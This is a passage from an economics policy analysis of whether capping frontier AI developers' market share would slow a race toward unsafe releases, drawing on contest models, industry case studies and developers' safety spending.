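Multiplying the two middle factors gives the chance that both AIs are safe. The developers compete in the second period only if both are safe, so a head start benefits a developer only in that case.

For example, let λ be 0.55 and δ, ρ and *L* be 1. A developer that releases early and alone expects to lose 0.10 in the first period, because 0.45 × 1 − 0.55 × 1 = −0.10. It would release early only to win a larger share later. If both developers wait, each earns 0.225 over the two periods, and if both release early, each earns 0.175. The table shows how the other payoffs change with *k*.

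| Share an early releaser keeps (*k*) | Gain from pre-empting | Payoff from releasing early alone | Payoff from waiting while the rival releases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.135 | 0.260 | 0.090 | Both release early |
| 0.7 | 0.090 | 0.215 | 0.135 | Either both release early or both wait |
| 0.6 | 0.045 | 0.170 | 0.180 | Both wait |

At 0.8, the gain is larger than the 0.10 loss, so each developer releases early, whatever the other does. This is a race to the bottom, since both would earn more if both waited. At 0.6, each earns more by waiting, whatever the other does.

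When *k* is 0.7, each developer does best by copying the other. A developer loses less by releasing early if its rival does too, because each then has half the customers and expects to lose only 0.05. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out. Under a cap of 70 percent, both developers could therefore wait, but they might still race. Waiting becomes the only outcome once *k* falls below about 0.61.

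A preliminary paper, *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), also finds that two developers release their systems earlier when the first mover keeps a larger share.

Real markets have more than two developers, so the closest equivalent of *k* − ½ is probably the leader's share minus an even share. With four developers, an even share is 25 percent, and a 30 percent cap would cut the advantage of a leader with 45 percent of the market from 20 points to 5.

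### When the leader's share makes a difference

In this model, *k* matters only over a limited range of risk. When *L* is 1, a cap can change the outcome only if the chance that the AI is unsafe is between 50 and 67 percent. Below that range, releasing early is profitable even if a head start brings no extra customers, so both developers do it. Above it, both wait even if the first mover could keep the whole market.

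The range moves down when the developer loses more from an unsafe release. If *L* is 9, the range is 10 to about 18 percent, so a developer that thinks its model has a 5 percent chance of being unsafe would release early under any cap.

Similar models make the race worse. In the example, the two developers' risks are perfectly linked. If they were independent, the gain from pre-empting at *k* = 0.8 would fall from 0.135 to 0.061, and waiting would become a possible outcome, because a developer has less need to move first when its rival is likely to fail. Evidence suggests that frontier models share many of their errors, which makes this kind of race more likely.

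Choi and colleagues suggest making developers liable for more of the harm they cause, supporting open-weight models to reduce first-mover advantages, and giving academic researchers more computing power and data to try different approaches. In the example with *k* at 0.8, raising *L* from 1 to just over 1.31 would make both developers wait, with no change in market shares. They also think governments may have few ways to reduce a first-mover advantage and may need to regulate risky releases directly. They don't propose a share cap, which would be one way to reduce that advantage, though a blunt one.

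### A cap from the first day

In the model, a developer that releases alone has the whole market until its rival arrives. A cap that applied from the first day would limit its sales during that period as well, and could make an early release more attractive.

If a cap limits a lone early seller to 70 percent of the market in both periods, the seller's expected loss in the first period falls from 0.10 to 0.07 because it has fewer customers to harm. Releasing alone now earns it 0.245, more than the 0.225 it would earn if both developers waited, so both release early. If the cap applied only in the second period, both might have waited.

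This happens because Choi and colleagues assume that a developer's liability is proportional to its market share. That may be reasonable for faulty medical advice, but it makes little sense for an AI that escapes human control. If a developer were liable for the full amount after an unsafe release, regardless of its market share, releasing alone under the same cap would earn it only 0.08, and both developers would wait. A first-day cap therefore works better against dangers that don't depend on sales.

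### Learning from an early release

Tests miss some faults that appear only in use, so a low *k* can leave each developer waiting for the other to go first.

Suppose tests catch 85 percent of unsafe AIs, the other numbers stay the same and a cap reduces *k* to 0.52. Together, the two developers earn 0.35 if one releases early and the other learns from what happens, and 0.30 if both wait. But the one that releases early earns only 0.134, less than the 0.149 it would earn if both waited, so neither releases early. At *k* = 0.6, releasing early would earn 0.17, so one developer would do it.

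Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, but they measure it against the developers' joint profit. In the example, an early release has a 55 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, which falls to about 15 percent if both developers test first. By their welfare formula, society is better off with both waiting if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds about 1.13 times the benefit a safe AI brings in one period. The lost chance to learn is a serious drawback of a cap only for smaller harms that a developer can quickly reverse.

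### One large prize or several smaller ones

A cap that sends the leader's customers to its rivals divides the prize without shrinking it. Economists have long studied how dividing a prize affects effort. In 1902, the statistician Francis Galton asked how to split £100 between a first and a second prize, and suggested a ratio of three to one.

*The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (Moldovanu and Sela, 2000) examines how to divide a prize to get the most total effort from contestants of differing ability, each of whom knows only their own ability. If each extra unit of effort is no harder than the last, a single prize is best. Someone who wants to slow a race should in that case divide the prize.

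If each extra unit of effort is harder than the last, several prizes may produce more effort than one. A second prize makes the strongest contestants try less hard, because coming second is no longer so bad, but those in the middle try harder because they have a realistic chance of winning it. In frontier AI, a second prize would slow the leader and speed up the developers behind it. The narrower lead could make AI more dangerous by leaving the leader less time for precautions.

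Fang, Noe and Strack (2020), in *Turning Up the Heat*, find that making prizes more unequal always discourages effort among contestants of equal ability with rising costs. In an earlier summary with the same title, Strack (2017) specifies that contestants have complete information and all bear the cost of their effort, whether or not they win.

Doubling the speed of AI research plausibly takes more than double the resources, and Gan assumes it takes four times the research computing. The table applies that assumption to three equal developers in a contest that the fastest always wins. In equilibrium, each developer must choose its speed partly at random so that the others can't predict it.

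| How 100 is divided | Average speed | Average speed of the fastest developer |
|---|---|---|
| One prize of 100 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Two prizes of 50 | 5.6 | 6.7 |

Dividing the prize makes the average developer 11 percent faster and the fastest one 11 percent slower. This is safer only if the danger depends on the fastest developer alone, which is also true of adding a player to the Tullock contest.

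The third developer in this example gets nothing, but a cap would probably make last place worth more. In the example market, a 30 percent cap raises the smallest share from 10 to 16 percent. If four equal developers compete for the market's four places, each can count on the value of last place without trying, so they compete only for the rest. The rest is 100 − 4 × 10 = 60 percent of the market without the cap and 100 − 4 × 16 = 36 percent with it. The cap therefore cuts their total spending on the race by 40 percent and their average speed by about 19 percent. The real effect would be smaller, since a developer that stopped trying would not keep 16 percent of the market for long.

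*Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2018) finds that a single prize draws the most effort when extreme luck is rare, but that shared prizes draw the most when extreme luck is common. If AI progress depends on occasional huge breakthroughs, dividing the prize could speed up the race.

A cap might also replace one race for a lasting lead with a series of smaller races, since no developer could build a dominant position from one success. Klein and Schmutzler (2021), in *Incentives and Motivation in Dynamic Contests*, predicted that people try harder for one large prize that depends on past performance than for repeated small ones. Their experiment confirmed this, but the difference was smaller than they expected, partly because people who lost an early round of the repeated contest tried harder than those who won it.

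### How much the prize matters in Gan's model

The contest models don't include catastrophe, so they can't show how much risk a smaller prize would remove, but Gan's model of a takeoff period can. The table keeps his three developers and changes only the prize, which is 50 percent of the industry's value in his main scenario.

| Prize as a share of industry value | Computing spent on research | Chance of catastrophe |
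|---|---|---|
| 75% | 95% | 81.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 25% | 8.4% | 48.7% |
| None | 0.33% | 11.8% |

Cutting the prize from 50 to 25 percent of the industry's total value removes 26 percentage points of risk, and cutting it from 25 percent to zero removes another 37. To make the first cut, a cap would have to halve the prize if the lost value went to other developers. If that value disappeared, the industry's total would shrink too, so the cap would have to reduce the prize by two-thirds.

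Halving how much a head start helps in winning the prize has almost the same effect as halving the prize's share, because the model depends on the product of the two. A cap could also make a head start somewhat less useful if it helped late arrivals win customers.

These numbers depend heavily on the 75 percent starting point. When Gan lowers it to 25 percent, removing the prize altogether brings the risk down to about 10 percent. The 50 percent prize share is also his assumption.

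The model's result also depends on safety researchers making good use of the extra time. In Gan's main scenario, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by nearly two-thirds. If researchers learned nothing, slowing down would only prolong the danger, and a smaller prize would not make developers slow down.

### A smaller prize and a fourth developer

Gan doesn't analyze a market-share cap, but his formula can combine its two effects. The calculations below use his parameters but are not his.

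A fourth developer raises the hurdle for accepting another month of delay from 8.3 to 10.6 percent. The prize would have to fall by about 37 percent to bring the hurdle back to 8.3 percent.

| Developers | Hurdle if the prize stays the same (% a month) | Cut in the prize that restores 8.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.3 | None |
| 4 | 10.6 | 37% |
| 5 | 12.5 | 49% |
| 6 | 14.0 | 56% |

A cap that cut the prize by 37 percent and attracted one new developer would thus leave the risk unchanged. If it attracted no new developers, the same cut would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to roughly 64 percent.

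The other models require smaller cuts. The next table compares them for a race that grows from three developers to four.

| Model | Cut in the prize that offsets a fourth developer |
|---|---|
| Gan, with the industry's hazard divided among its developers | 37% |
| Gan, with each developer adding its own hazard | Roughly 30% |
| Armstrong and colleagues, if no team knows how capable any team is | 25% |
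| Tullock contest, to keep total spending the same | 11% |
| Polborn, if the newcomer is no more eager to win | None |

The second row is an estimate from a few of Gan's published results. The third assumes that a smaller prize makes each team mind less about losing to another.

In the simplified contest over a fixed pool of computing, a cap helps only if the leader's lost customers go to its rivals. When losers earn nothing, a smaller prize has no effect, because a developer with less to win also has less to lose in a disaster and so divides its computing between speed and safety as before. But if a cap sends customers to the losers, they have a reason to want the winner to be safe. With four developers, the risk returns to 40 percent, its level with three developers, once each loser gets a ninth of what the winner gets.

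### Would a real cap cut the prize that much?

If the prize consisted only of sales, a 30 percent cap would cut it by 84 percent, far more than 37 percent. In Gan's model with four developers, the winner ends up with 57 percent of the industry's value and each of the others with 14 percent, so the prize is the difference, 43 points. If the winner were capped at 30 percent and the customers it turned away spread evenly among the other three, each of them would have 23 percent and the prize would shrink to 7 points.

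In this case, the prize also needs to fall by less to offset a fourth developer. A 25 percent fall is sufficient, and a cap of 49 percent would achieve it, because the customers go to rivals, who then have more to lose in a catastrophe.

But the prize includes more than sales. UChicago Harris reports that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume companies see enormous value in being first to build artificial general intelligence. A cap on sales might leave most of that value intact. Suppose the cap reduces only the value that comes from sales. A 30 percent cap then offsets the entry of a fourth developer only if sales make up at least 29 percent of the total value at stake. If the cap attracts two new developers instead of one, sales must make up at least 57 percent.

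The leader can also protect its profits by raising prices. Suppose its customers are as sensitive to price as developer A's were, and half of the original price covers the cost of serving them. To cut its share of users or tokens from 57 to 30 percent, the leader would raise its price by 38 percent. Its volume would fall by almost half, but its profit would fall by less than 8 percent. The cap would then offset the effect of a fourth developer only if profits from sales made up at least half of the value at stake. A cap on revenue would be harder to get around by raising prices.

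Nobody seems to have measured how much of the prize comes from sales. A 30 percent cap could plausibly slow developers enough to offset the effect of one new rival if they mainly want the large, lasting revenue that would repay their spending on chips. It probably wouldn't if their main goal is to be first to build AI that can do almost any work.

Developers would also have to believe that the cap will still apply when the race is over. A company that expects to build the most powerful technology in history may well doubt that a limit on its sales will last. If developers gave the cap only an even chance of lasting, sales would have to make up 59 percent of the value at stake, instead of 29 percent, for the cap to offset the effect of a fourth developer. If the leader could also raise its prices, the cap would not quite offset that effect even if sales made up all of the value.

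## What other industries show about concentration and the pace of innovation

Economists have studied for decades whether industries with a few large companies innovate faster or slower than those with many. No study appears to have measured this for frontier AI, so the evidence comes from industries such as computer chips, hard disks and telephones.

Nearly all of these economists treat faster innovation as a benefit, but in a safety race it may be a danger. For someone who wants frontier AI to slow down, a finding that concentration slows innovation is therefore an argument for concentration.

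### Arrow and Schumpeter

In 1942, the economist Joseph Schumpeter argued that concentrated markets are good for innovation. Large firms with secure profits can fund research, and the prospect of market power gives them a reason to. Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, fits his argument. It employed about 1 percent of the country's scientists and engineers in 1950, and its researchers are credited with the transistor, the solar cell and the laser (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, 2017).

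Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist has less to gain from innovation than a newcomer. Suppose a new product would earn its seller $100 a year. A monopolist that already earns $60 from an older product gains only $40 by replacing it, while a newcomer gains the full $100. Economists call this the replacement effect. The survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes a 2017 study by Mitsuru Igami in which this effect helps explain why newcomers to the hard-disk industry were more likely than established makers to introduce new products.

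A share cap would put a leader that had reached it in a position like that of Arrow's monopolist, even if the leader had only 30 percent of the market. The leader couldn't take more customers from its rivals, so its new model would mostly replace its own old one. A follower with room to grow would be closer to Arrow's newcomer. Schumpeter's argument implies that a cap would also weaken every developer's hope of market power and leave the leader with less money for research.

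### What a better model is worth to a capped leader

A market leader at its cap can still profit from a better model by charging more for it. Developer A in the earlier example loses about 2 percent of its volume for each 1 percent it raises its price. Suppose half of its original price covers the cost of serving customers, and a better model would let it sell 10 percent more at any price. In the table, the cap is assumed to cut A's sales by a third while the size of the market stays the same.

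| Limit on A | What A does with the better model | Extra profit, as a share of A's profit before the cap |
|---|---|---|
| None | Sells 10% more at the same price | 10% |
| 30% of users or tokens | Raises its price by 5% | 8% |
| 30% of revenue | Raises its price by 10% and sells 9% less | 4% |

A cap on users or tokens preserves most of a developer's commercial incentive to improve its model. A cap on revenue removes more than half of that incentive, because a developer at the cap can increase its profit only by earning the same revenue from fewer sales, which cost less to serve.

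A capped leader also has less to fear from falling behind. At A's original price, customers want 45 units but A may supply only 30, so demand could fall by a third before A sold less than its limit. A would keep its share until then, though it would have to lower its price as demand fell.

Followers have more room to grow, but the cap limits them too. In the example, once A's customers have moved, C can gain at most another 6 points and B can't grow at all. If the developers with the most customers also have the best models, the two leading companies lose the most incentive to innovate under the cap.

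### The inverted U

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues made the best-known attempt to reconcile Arrow and Schumpeter in *Competition and Innovation* (2005). In their model, each industry has two firms, which are either level or one step apart in technology. Level firms innovate to escape competition with each other. Fiercer competition reduces what they earn while level, so they gain more by pulling ahead. But it also makes catching up less rewarding, so firms that have fallen behind try less hard.

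As competition increases, innovation rises and then falls, in the shape of an upside-down U. When competition is weak, evenly matched firms have little reason to innovate, so they stay level most of the time, and more competition speeds up innovation. When competition is already fierce, one firm soon pulls ahead and the other is slow to catch up. Industries then spend most of their time with one firm behind and discouraged, and more competition slows innovation.

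Aghion and colleagues studied the link between competition and innovation in 311 companies listed in London, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to patents that later ones cited often, and competition by how thin profit margins were. Innovation peaked at an average margin of about 5 percent and was lower on either side. Since successful innovation can reduce competition, they also looked at changes in competition caused by government policy, such as privatisations and the European single market, and found a similar curve. When they measured innovation by research spending instead, for which they had much less data, the curve had the same shape but was not statistically significant.

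Later work gives the inverted U mixed support. Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation*, found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation among American manufacturers. He suggests that firms in British industries were closer to each other in technology, which would give them a stronger incentive to innovate to escape competition. Gelman (2025), in *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"*, reanalysed the British data with a curve that could have levelled off instead of falling, and found a probability of over 99 percent that it rises and then falls. But this result assumes that the curve has the same shape in every industry, and Gelman remains concerned about using patents to measure innovation and profit margins to measure competition.

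Profit margins would be an especially poor measure of competition in frontier AI. On the scale that Aghion and colleagues use, a score of 1 means perfect competition, and a company that loses money scores above 1. A developer that loses money because it is spending heavily to win a dominant position could therefore appear to have no prospect of market power.

### A cap is different from more competition

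It is tempting to treat a cap as a dose of competition and read its effect off the inverted U. In the model, however, the two work differently. A level firm's rate of innovation is

√(*h*² + 2(*π*₁ − *π*₀)) − *h*

where *π*₁ is a leader's profit, *π*₀ is the profit of each firm when they are level, and *h* is the rate at which a laggard catches up by copying, without doing any research. Profits are fractions of the industry's revenue. More competition lowers *π*₀, which widens the gap between the two profits and gives level firms more to gain. A cap lowers *π*₁, which narrows the gap.

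Suppose a leader's profit is 0.5, level firms earn 0.15 each, a laggard earns nothing and *h* is 0.1. Level firms then innovate at a rate of √(0.01 + 0.7) − 0.1 = 0.74. If a cap moves 0.1 of profit from the leader to the laggard, the rate falls to √(0.01 + 0.5) − 0.1 = 0.61. The laggard also slows down, by about 31 percent, because it now earns something without catching up. In the full model, the industry's overall pace of innovation falls by about 23 percent with these numbers. This calculation extends Aghion and colleagues' model to a case they don't consider.

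The model supports the view that a cap would slow a race, but it considers only firms' incentives and ignores their resources. A real laggard may be short of chips rather than motivation, in which case extra revenue would speed it up. The model also assumes that a leading firm does no research because its rival would immediately copy its previous technology, but frontier developers clearly continue their research when they are ahead.

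### Intel and AMD

Goettler and Gordon (2011), in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, modeled the market for personal computer processors, where Intel led and AMD was its only serious rival. In their model, the leader can keep investing, and customers decide whether to upgrade now or wait. They fitted the model to prices, quality, sales and research spending from 1993 to 2004, then simulated the industry under other conditions.

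| Simulated market | Pace of innovation compared with the actual rivalry |
|---|---|
| Intel alone | 4.2% faster |
| AMD shut out of half the market | 4.8% faster |
| Intel against an equally strong rival | 16% slower |

Without AMD, Intel would have innovated slightly faster because its new chips would still have competed with its old ones. To sell a new processor to someone who already owned one, Intel had to offer a clear improvement, and without a rival it could have charged more for the upgrade. Prices would have been 50 percent higher, and customers would have been worse off by $12 billion a year despite the better chips.

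The faster pace would also have been expensive. In the simulation, research spending doubles, from $830 million a quarter for the two companies together to $1,672 million for Intel alone, but progress is only 4.2 percent faster. If frontier AI were similar, a policy could change developers' budgets a lot without changing the pace much.

Shutting AMD out of half the market comes closest, in these studies, to limiting how much one company can sell, but it restricts the follower, whereas a cap would restrict the leader and reserve customers for followers. The simulation with an equally strong rival is closer to the balanced market that a cap aims for, and innovation slows in that simulation. But the cause of that slowdown may not apply under a cap. Price competition between equal rivals reduces the rewards of research, whereas a leader at its cap has no reason to cut prices to win customers.

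Whether a monopoly innovates faster in this model depends on the market. If enough new buyers kept arriving, Intel alone would innovate more slowly than the two rivals, because upgrades would matter less. The same happens if buyers care a lot about quality and little about price. Frontier AI's revenue has grown far faster than the chip market's did, which suggests that competition speeds up AI innovation. But customers pay for AI by the month or by the token and don't own an old model that the new one has to beat. This points the other way, because Goettler and Gordon found that when products lose their value faster, innovation falls more with two equal rivals than with a monopoly.

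The pace of innovation also depends on how easily followers can copy the leader. With no copying, a follower that falls seven steps behind stops trying to catch up, and the leader then innovates more slowly. Two rivals innovate faster than a monopoly only if copying is moderately easy. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months on cyber tests, so copying in AI is probably far from impossible, but nobody has worked out how easy it is.

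### Hard disks

The hard-disk industry shrank from a dozen makers to three in twenty years, mostly through mergers. In *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, Igami and Uetake (2020) modelled how hard-disk companies decided whether to enter, innovate, merge or quit. They found that the incentive to innovate rises with the number of rivals, then levels off. In an LSE Business Review article, they put this levelling off at four or five companies. Beyond that, another weak rival has little effect on strong companies, and weak companies expect to leave the industry anyway.

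This suggests that a cap that took an industry from two serious developers to four would speed up innovation, while a sixth or seventh developer would make little difference. Frontier AI has three serious developers and several others close behind, so it is probably close to the point where adding more would barely change the pace.

Igami and Uetake also simulated the industry under stricter and looser merger rules. The table shows results that they presented in 2019.

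| Mergers stop when this many companies remain | Average number of companies | Total innovations | Average level of the best technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.80 | 45.5 | 13.62 |
| 2 | 6.12 | 47.8 | 13.71 |
| 3 (actual policy) | 6.24 | 48.8 | 13.73 |
| 6 | 6.46 | 50.5 | 13.75 |

The strictest merger rule produces 11 percent more innovations than allowing mergers to monopoly, but many of these come from followers catching up. The best technology in the industry improves by only 1 percent on the model's scale, which is a modest effect if the danger depends mainly on the most advanced developer.

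Merger rules have such small effects partly because a government that blocks a merger still can't stop the companies from going bankrupt. A cap would send customers to weak companies, which might keep more of them in business than a merger rule could.

The right threshold is less certain than the overall pattern. In a 2016 draft, Igami and Uetake concluded that mergers should stop at five companies. The published version finds that the usual rule of three is about right.

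Real mergers in the same industry don't clearly support the simulations. *Mergers and Innovation* (Bennato, Davies and colleagues, 2019) examines mergers in 2011 and 2012 that cut the number of hard disk makers from five to three. Seagate's research spending, patents and new products all increased afterwards, and the cost of storage to users fell. The results for Western Digital were mixed. The paper also cites a study of mobile phone operators in which each company invested more in concentrated markets, but the industry as a whole did not. The pattern is similar in the Tullock contest, where having fewer competitors raises each one's investment but not the total.

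*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a model by Brett Hollenbeck in which allowing mergers leads to substantially more innovation in the long run, because the chance of a merger encourages companies to enter and invest. Igami and Uetake also find this incentive in the hard disk industry, but there the loss of competition after the mergers outweighs it. A cap would stop a leader at its limit from buying a rival and keeping the rival's customers. If investors fund AI start-ups partly in the hope of selling them to a leader, a cap would make that funding harder to find.

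### When Bell lost its hold on the market

The American telephone company AT&T and its subsidiaries were known as the Bell System. In 1956, an antitrust settlement with the government barred Bell from entering any industry other than telecommunications and required it to license 7,820 existing patents for free. Watzinger and colleagues compared these patents with similar ones from other companies. Over the next five years, the number of inventions by other companies that built on Bell's patents rose by 17 percent. The increase was about 32 percent for start-ups and individual inventors, but only 6 percent for large, old companies. Four companies that already had access to Bell's patents showed no increase, which suggests that the free licences were the cause.

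None of this growth happened in telephone equipment, the market the government had wanted to open. Bell's local telephone companies kept buying from Bell's own factory, so rivals had the technology but couldn't reach the customers. A market-share cap would have the opposite weakness, because it would free up customers without giving trailing developers the technology to serve them well.

The 1984 breakup of the Bell System opened the local telephone companies to other equipment suppliers. It separated them from the rest of Bell, and the share of their equipment bought from Bell's factory fell from 92 percent in 1982 to 58 percent in 1986. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) estimates that patenting in Bell's fields rose by 19 percent compared with similar fields, with a margin of error from 7 to 31 percent. Bell's own patents fell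 by 24 percent, though the number of its most important patents didn't fall, and other companies' patents more than made up for the decline. The paper also finds a similar increase in patenting, of 15 percent, in oil technology after the breakup of Standard Oil in 1911.

This is the strongest evidence here that taking customers from a dominant company speeds up an industry, which would be a concern for frontier AI. But both monopolies had controlled something their rivals depended on, either local telephone lines or the transport of oil. Frontier developers already compete for customers, so a cap would free less innovation that had been held back.

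### The direction of research

The 1956 settlement changed what Bell worked on more than how fast it innovated. Bell's total number of patents stayed close to what Watzinger and colleagues would have expected without the settlement, and Bell Laboratories grew from 10,000 staff in 1955 to 15,000 in 1965. But more of its patents were in communications, the only business it was still allowed to be in. Bell had little reason to cut research because regulators let it earn a set return on its investments, a guarantee that a capped AI developer would not have.

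After the 1984 breakup, research in Bell's fields became more varied. Watzinger and Schnitzer counted how many narrow categories of technology had at least one new patent each year, and the number rose about 9 percent more than in comparable fields. New patents also differed more in wording from earlier ones. If a cap had a similar effect on AI, developers might try more ways of building models, which could make the models' failures less alike. But these categories sort inventions by technology, so they don't show how much research went into making products safer.

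Bell was free to grow in its main business but barred from all others. A developer at its cap would be in the opposite position. Depending on how the law defined the market, it could still sell robots, design chips or discover drugs. Its scientists would probably move to work that the cap didn't cover.

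## Whether smaller developers would invest less in safety

A 30 percent cap would make the largest developer in the example market a third smaller and let two of its smaller rivals grow. Economists give three reasons to expect large companies to take more care than small ones. Large companies can spread a fixed cost over more sales, they bear more of the damage they do to their own market, and they lose more when the whole industry's reputation suffers. Each reason applies only partly to frontier AI.

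### Spreading a fixed cost

In *A Reprise of Size and R&D* (1996), Wesley Cohen and Steven Klepper studied cost spreading, in which a discovery that saves a little on every unit is worth ten times as much to a company that sells ten times as many units. This would explain why research spending within an industry rises roughly in proportion to company size. It would also explain why large companies get fewer innovations per dollar, since they keep funding projects that a small company would find too expensive.

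Safety research can work the same way. Suppose the example market is worth $100 billion a year, so A earns $45 billion. Suppose also that each developer risks an accident that would cost it a year's revenue, and that a safety programme would cut the yearly chance of that accident by two percentage points. The programme costs $0.8 billion a year whatever the developer's size. It is worth $0.9 billion a year to A (2 percent of $45 billion), so A pays for it. Under a 30 percent cap, no developer can earn more than $30 billion, so the programme is worth at most $0.6 billion a year to any of them, and none pays for it.

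A cheaper programme can give the opposite result, because the cap also makes C and D larger.

| Yearly cost of the programme | Revenue at which it pays | Who buys it without a cap | Who buys it under a 30 percent cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25 billion | $12.5 billion | A, B and C | All four |
| $0.4 billion | $20 billion | A and B | A, B and C |
| $0.8 billion | $40 billion | A | Nobody |

The cap ends the industry's most ambitious safety work but leads more developers to do basic safety work. If one careless developer is enough to cause a disaster, a basic programme at D may be worth more than an advanced one at A. But if only A's models are capable enough to be dangerous, losing A's programme matters more.

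Whether a safety programme pays for itself depends on the developer's revenue, not its market share. At $0.8 billion a year, the programme needs a developer with $40 billion in revenue, which a 30 percent cap allows once the market exceeds about $133 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI together were earning about $131 billion a year in late 2026, so the whole market is probably already large enough. But the cost of adequate safety work may be growing too, which would raise the revenue needed.

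Cohen and Klepper also assume that companies use most discoveries in their own products and don't expect those discoveries to make them grow quickly. A developer that expects to triple its sales will invest with its future size in mind, and a cap would limit that size.

Some safety costs grow with use. Monitoring AI agents, for example, takes more computing when there are more agents to watch, so a large developer has little advantage there. Other costs, such as researching new safety methods and testing each new model, are about the same however many customers the developer has.

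### Sharing the tools

If developers share safety tools, investment in them depends on the size of the group that pays. Suppose $0.6 billion of the programme's cost is research that anyone could use once published, and each developer pays another $0.2 billion to fit the results to its own models. Without a cap, A would do the research for its own benefit. If it published the results, B and C would gain by adopting them and D would break even.

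Under the cap, A would no longer do the research alone. All four developers together would pay $1.4 billion for a benefit of $2 billion, so a joint programme would still be worthwhile, but each would prefer to let the others pay for the research. A government could solve this by paying the $0.6 billion itself.

Anthropic's chief executive makes a related argument for being large in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He writes that other companies can adopt a developer's safety methods once it publishes them, and that good practices attract staff, so rivals copy those practices to try to win them back. He thinks this "Race to the Top" works better when the developer is ahead, though it still works to some extent when it is behind. He also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, a drawback that the programme example leaves out.

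### Who bears the harm

A large developer also has more reason than a small one to avoid accidents that frighten customers away from AI in general. Suppose an accident at any one developer costs the industry $10 billion in sales, split in proportion to market share. If A caused the accident, it would lose $4.5 billion without a cap and $3 billion with one. If D caused it, D would lose $1 billion without a cap and $1.6 billion with one.

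If each developer's chance of causing an accident is proportional to its sales, the company responsible bears, on average, a share of the loss equal to the sum of the squared market shares. The cap lowers that average from 32.5 to 26.3 percent. If all four developers are equally likely to cause the accident, the average is 25 percent with or without the cap. Vipra and Korinek are therefore right that concentration can make developers take more account of the risks they create, but a 30 percent cap would have little effect on this in a market of four developers.

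Size makes even less difference for the worst dangers. Suppose a catastrophe costs A a year's revenue and the rest of the world $1 trillion. A bears 4.3 percent of the total without a cap and 2.9 percent with one, so it ignores more than 95 percent of the harm in both cases.

Liability would change the answer more than a cap would. Suppose each accident does $24 billion of damage to outsiders and the developer has to pay for all of it. Under the cap, D would then lose $40 billion in an accident, made up of the damages and its own $16 billion in earnings. The safety programme is worth 2 percent of that to D, or $0.8 billion, which equals its cost, and it is worth more to the other three developers. Without the cap, D earns only $10 billion, so the damages would have to reach $30 billion before the programme was worth its cost to D. A cap could therefore make liability more effective at getting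 the smallest developer to invest in safety.

This assumes that D can pay. A company with $16 billion in revenue might go bankrupt before it paid $24 billion, and it has little reason to worry about damages larger than it can pay. A government could require developers to carry insurance, but an insurer might charge more to a small developer with a short track record.

### A shared reputation

People often judge a company by its industry because they can't see how it has behaved. Jean Tirole modelled this in *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996). In his model, when outsiders know little about each member's past, good behaviour does less to improve a member's own reputation, and a group can keep a bad reputation long after the people who earned it have left.

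Jason Winfree and Jill McCluskey applied the idea to food in *Collective Reputation and Quality* (2005). Apple growers in one region share its reputation as a common resource. A grower who sells poor apples keeps all the savings but bears only part of the damage to that reputation, and the temptation to sell them grows with the number of growers. Winfree and McCluskey see this as a reason for minimum quality standards.

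In the example market, suppose a developer can save $0.5 billion by cutting corners, at an expected cost to the industry of 2 percent of industry sales, or $2 billion. A developer with more than a quarter of the market would lose more from its share of that cost than it saved. A and B therefore avoid cutting corners with or without a 30 percent cap. C and D cut corners in both cases, although C, at 24 percent, is close to the threshold. Under a 20 percent cap, no developer would be large enough to have this reason to avoid cutting corners.

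Frontier developers may not share much of a reputation. Customers usually know whose model they are using, and independent testers publish results by name. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* calls the security breach at Hugging Face the "OpenAI-Hugging Face incident", so the blame was easy to assign. The industry's reputation probably matters more with voters and lawmakers, who may respond to one company's accident with rules for every developer.

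If blame does fall on the right company, a developer can also use safety to win customers and staff. That could matter more to a newcomer than to a company that already has both.

### What developers spend on safety

No public source appears to compare safety budgets, staff or computing power by size of developer. The best single figure is from Anthropic, which used 6 percent of its research computing for safety in one week of July 2026. Applying that share to the roughly two-thirds of its half-year computing bill that didn't go to serving customers gives around $360 million, or about 2 percent of revenue.

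The yearly rate would be about $720 million before salaries, close to the cost of the programme in the example. A developer with $1 billion in revenue would have to spend 72 percent of it to match Anthropic. If it spent the same 2 percent, it would spend about $20 million. If every developer spent the same fraction of its revenue, total safety spending would not change, but a cap would divide that spending among smaller programmes, some of which would repeat each other's research.

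OpenAI's new system for monitoring its models has a computing overhead of about 20 percent, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). This can't be compared with Anthropic's 6 percent, which is a share of research computing. There is also a dispute over whether OpenAI still has its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says that it remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

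Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers seem to have published no comparable figures. The companies' own rules don't require them to. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes a company officer responsible for ensuring that safety work gets enough resources, but it doesn't require the company's public risk reports to include spending.

Without such figures, the main evidence on size is the independent safety ratings, which mostly favour the best-known developers but can't show that size is the cause. Anthropic's history doesn't fit that explanation well. It was the first company to publish a safety framework of this kind, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, and it did so in September 2023, when OpenAI was far ahead of it in the market. In that framework, Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. It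 replaced the promise in February 2026, a few months before it passed OpenAI in revenue.

### Promises that depend on rivals

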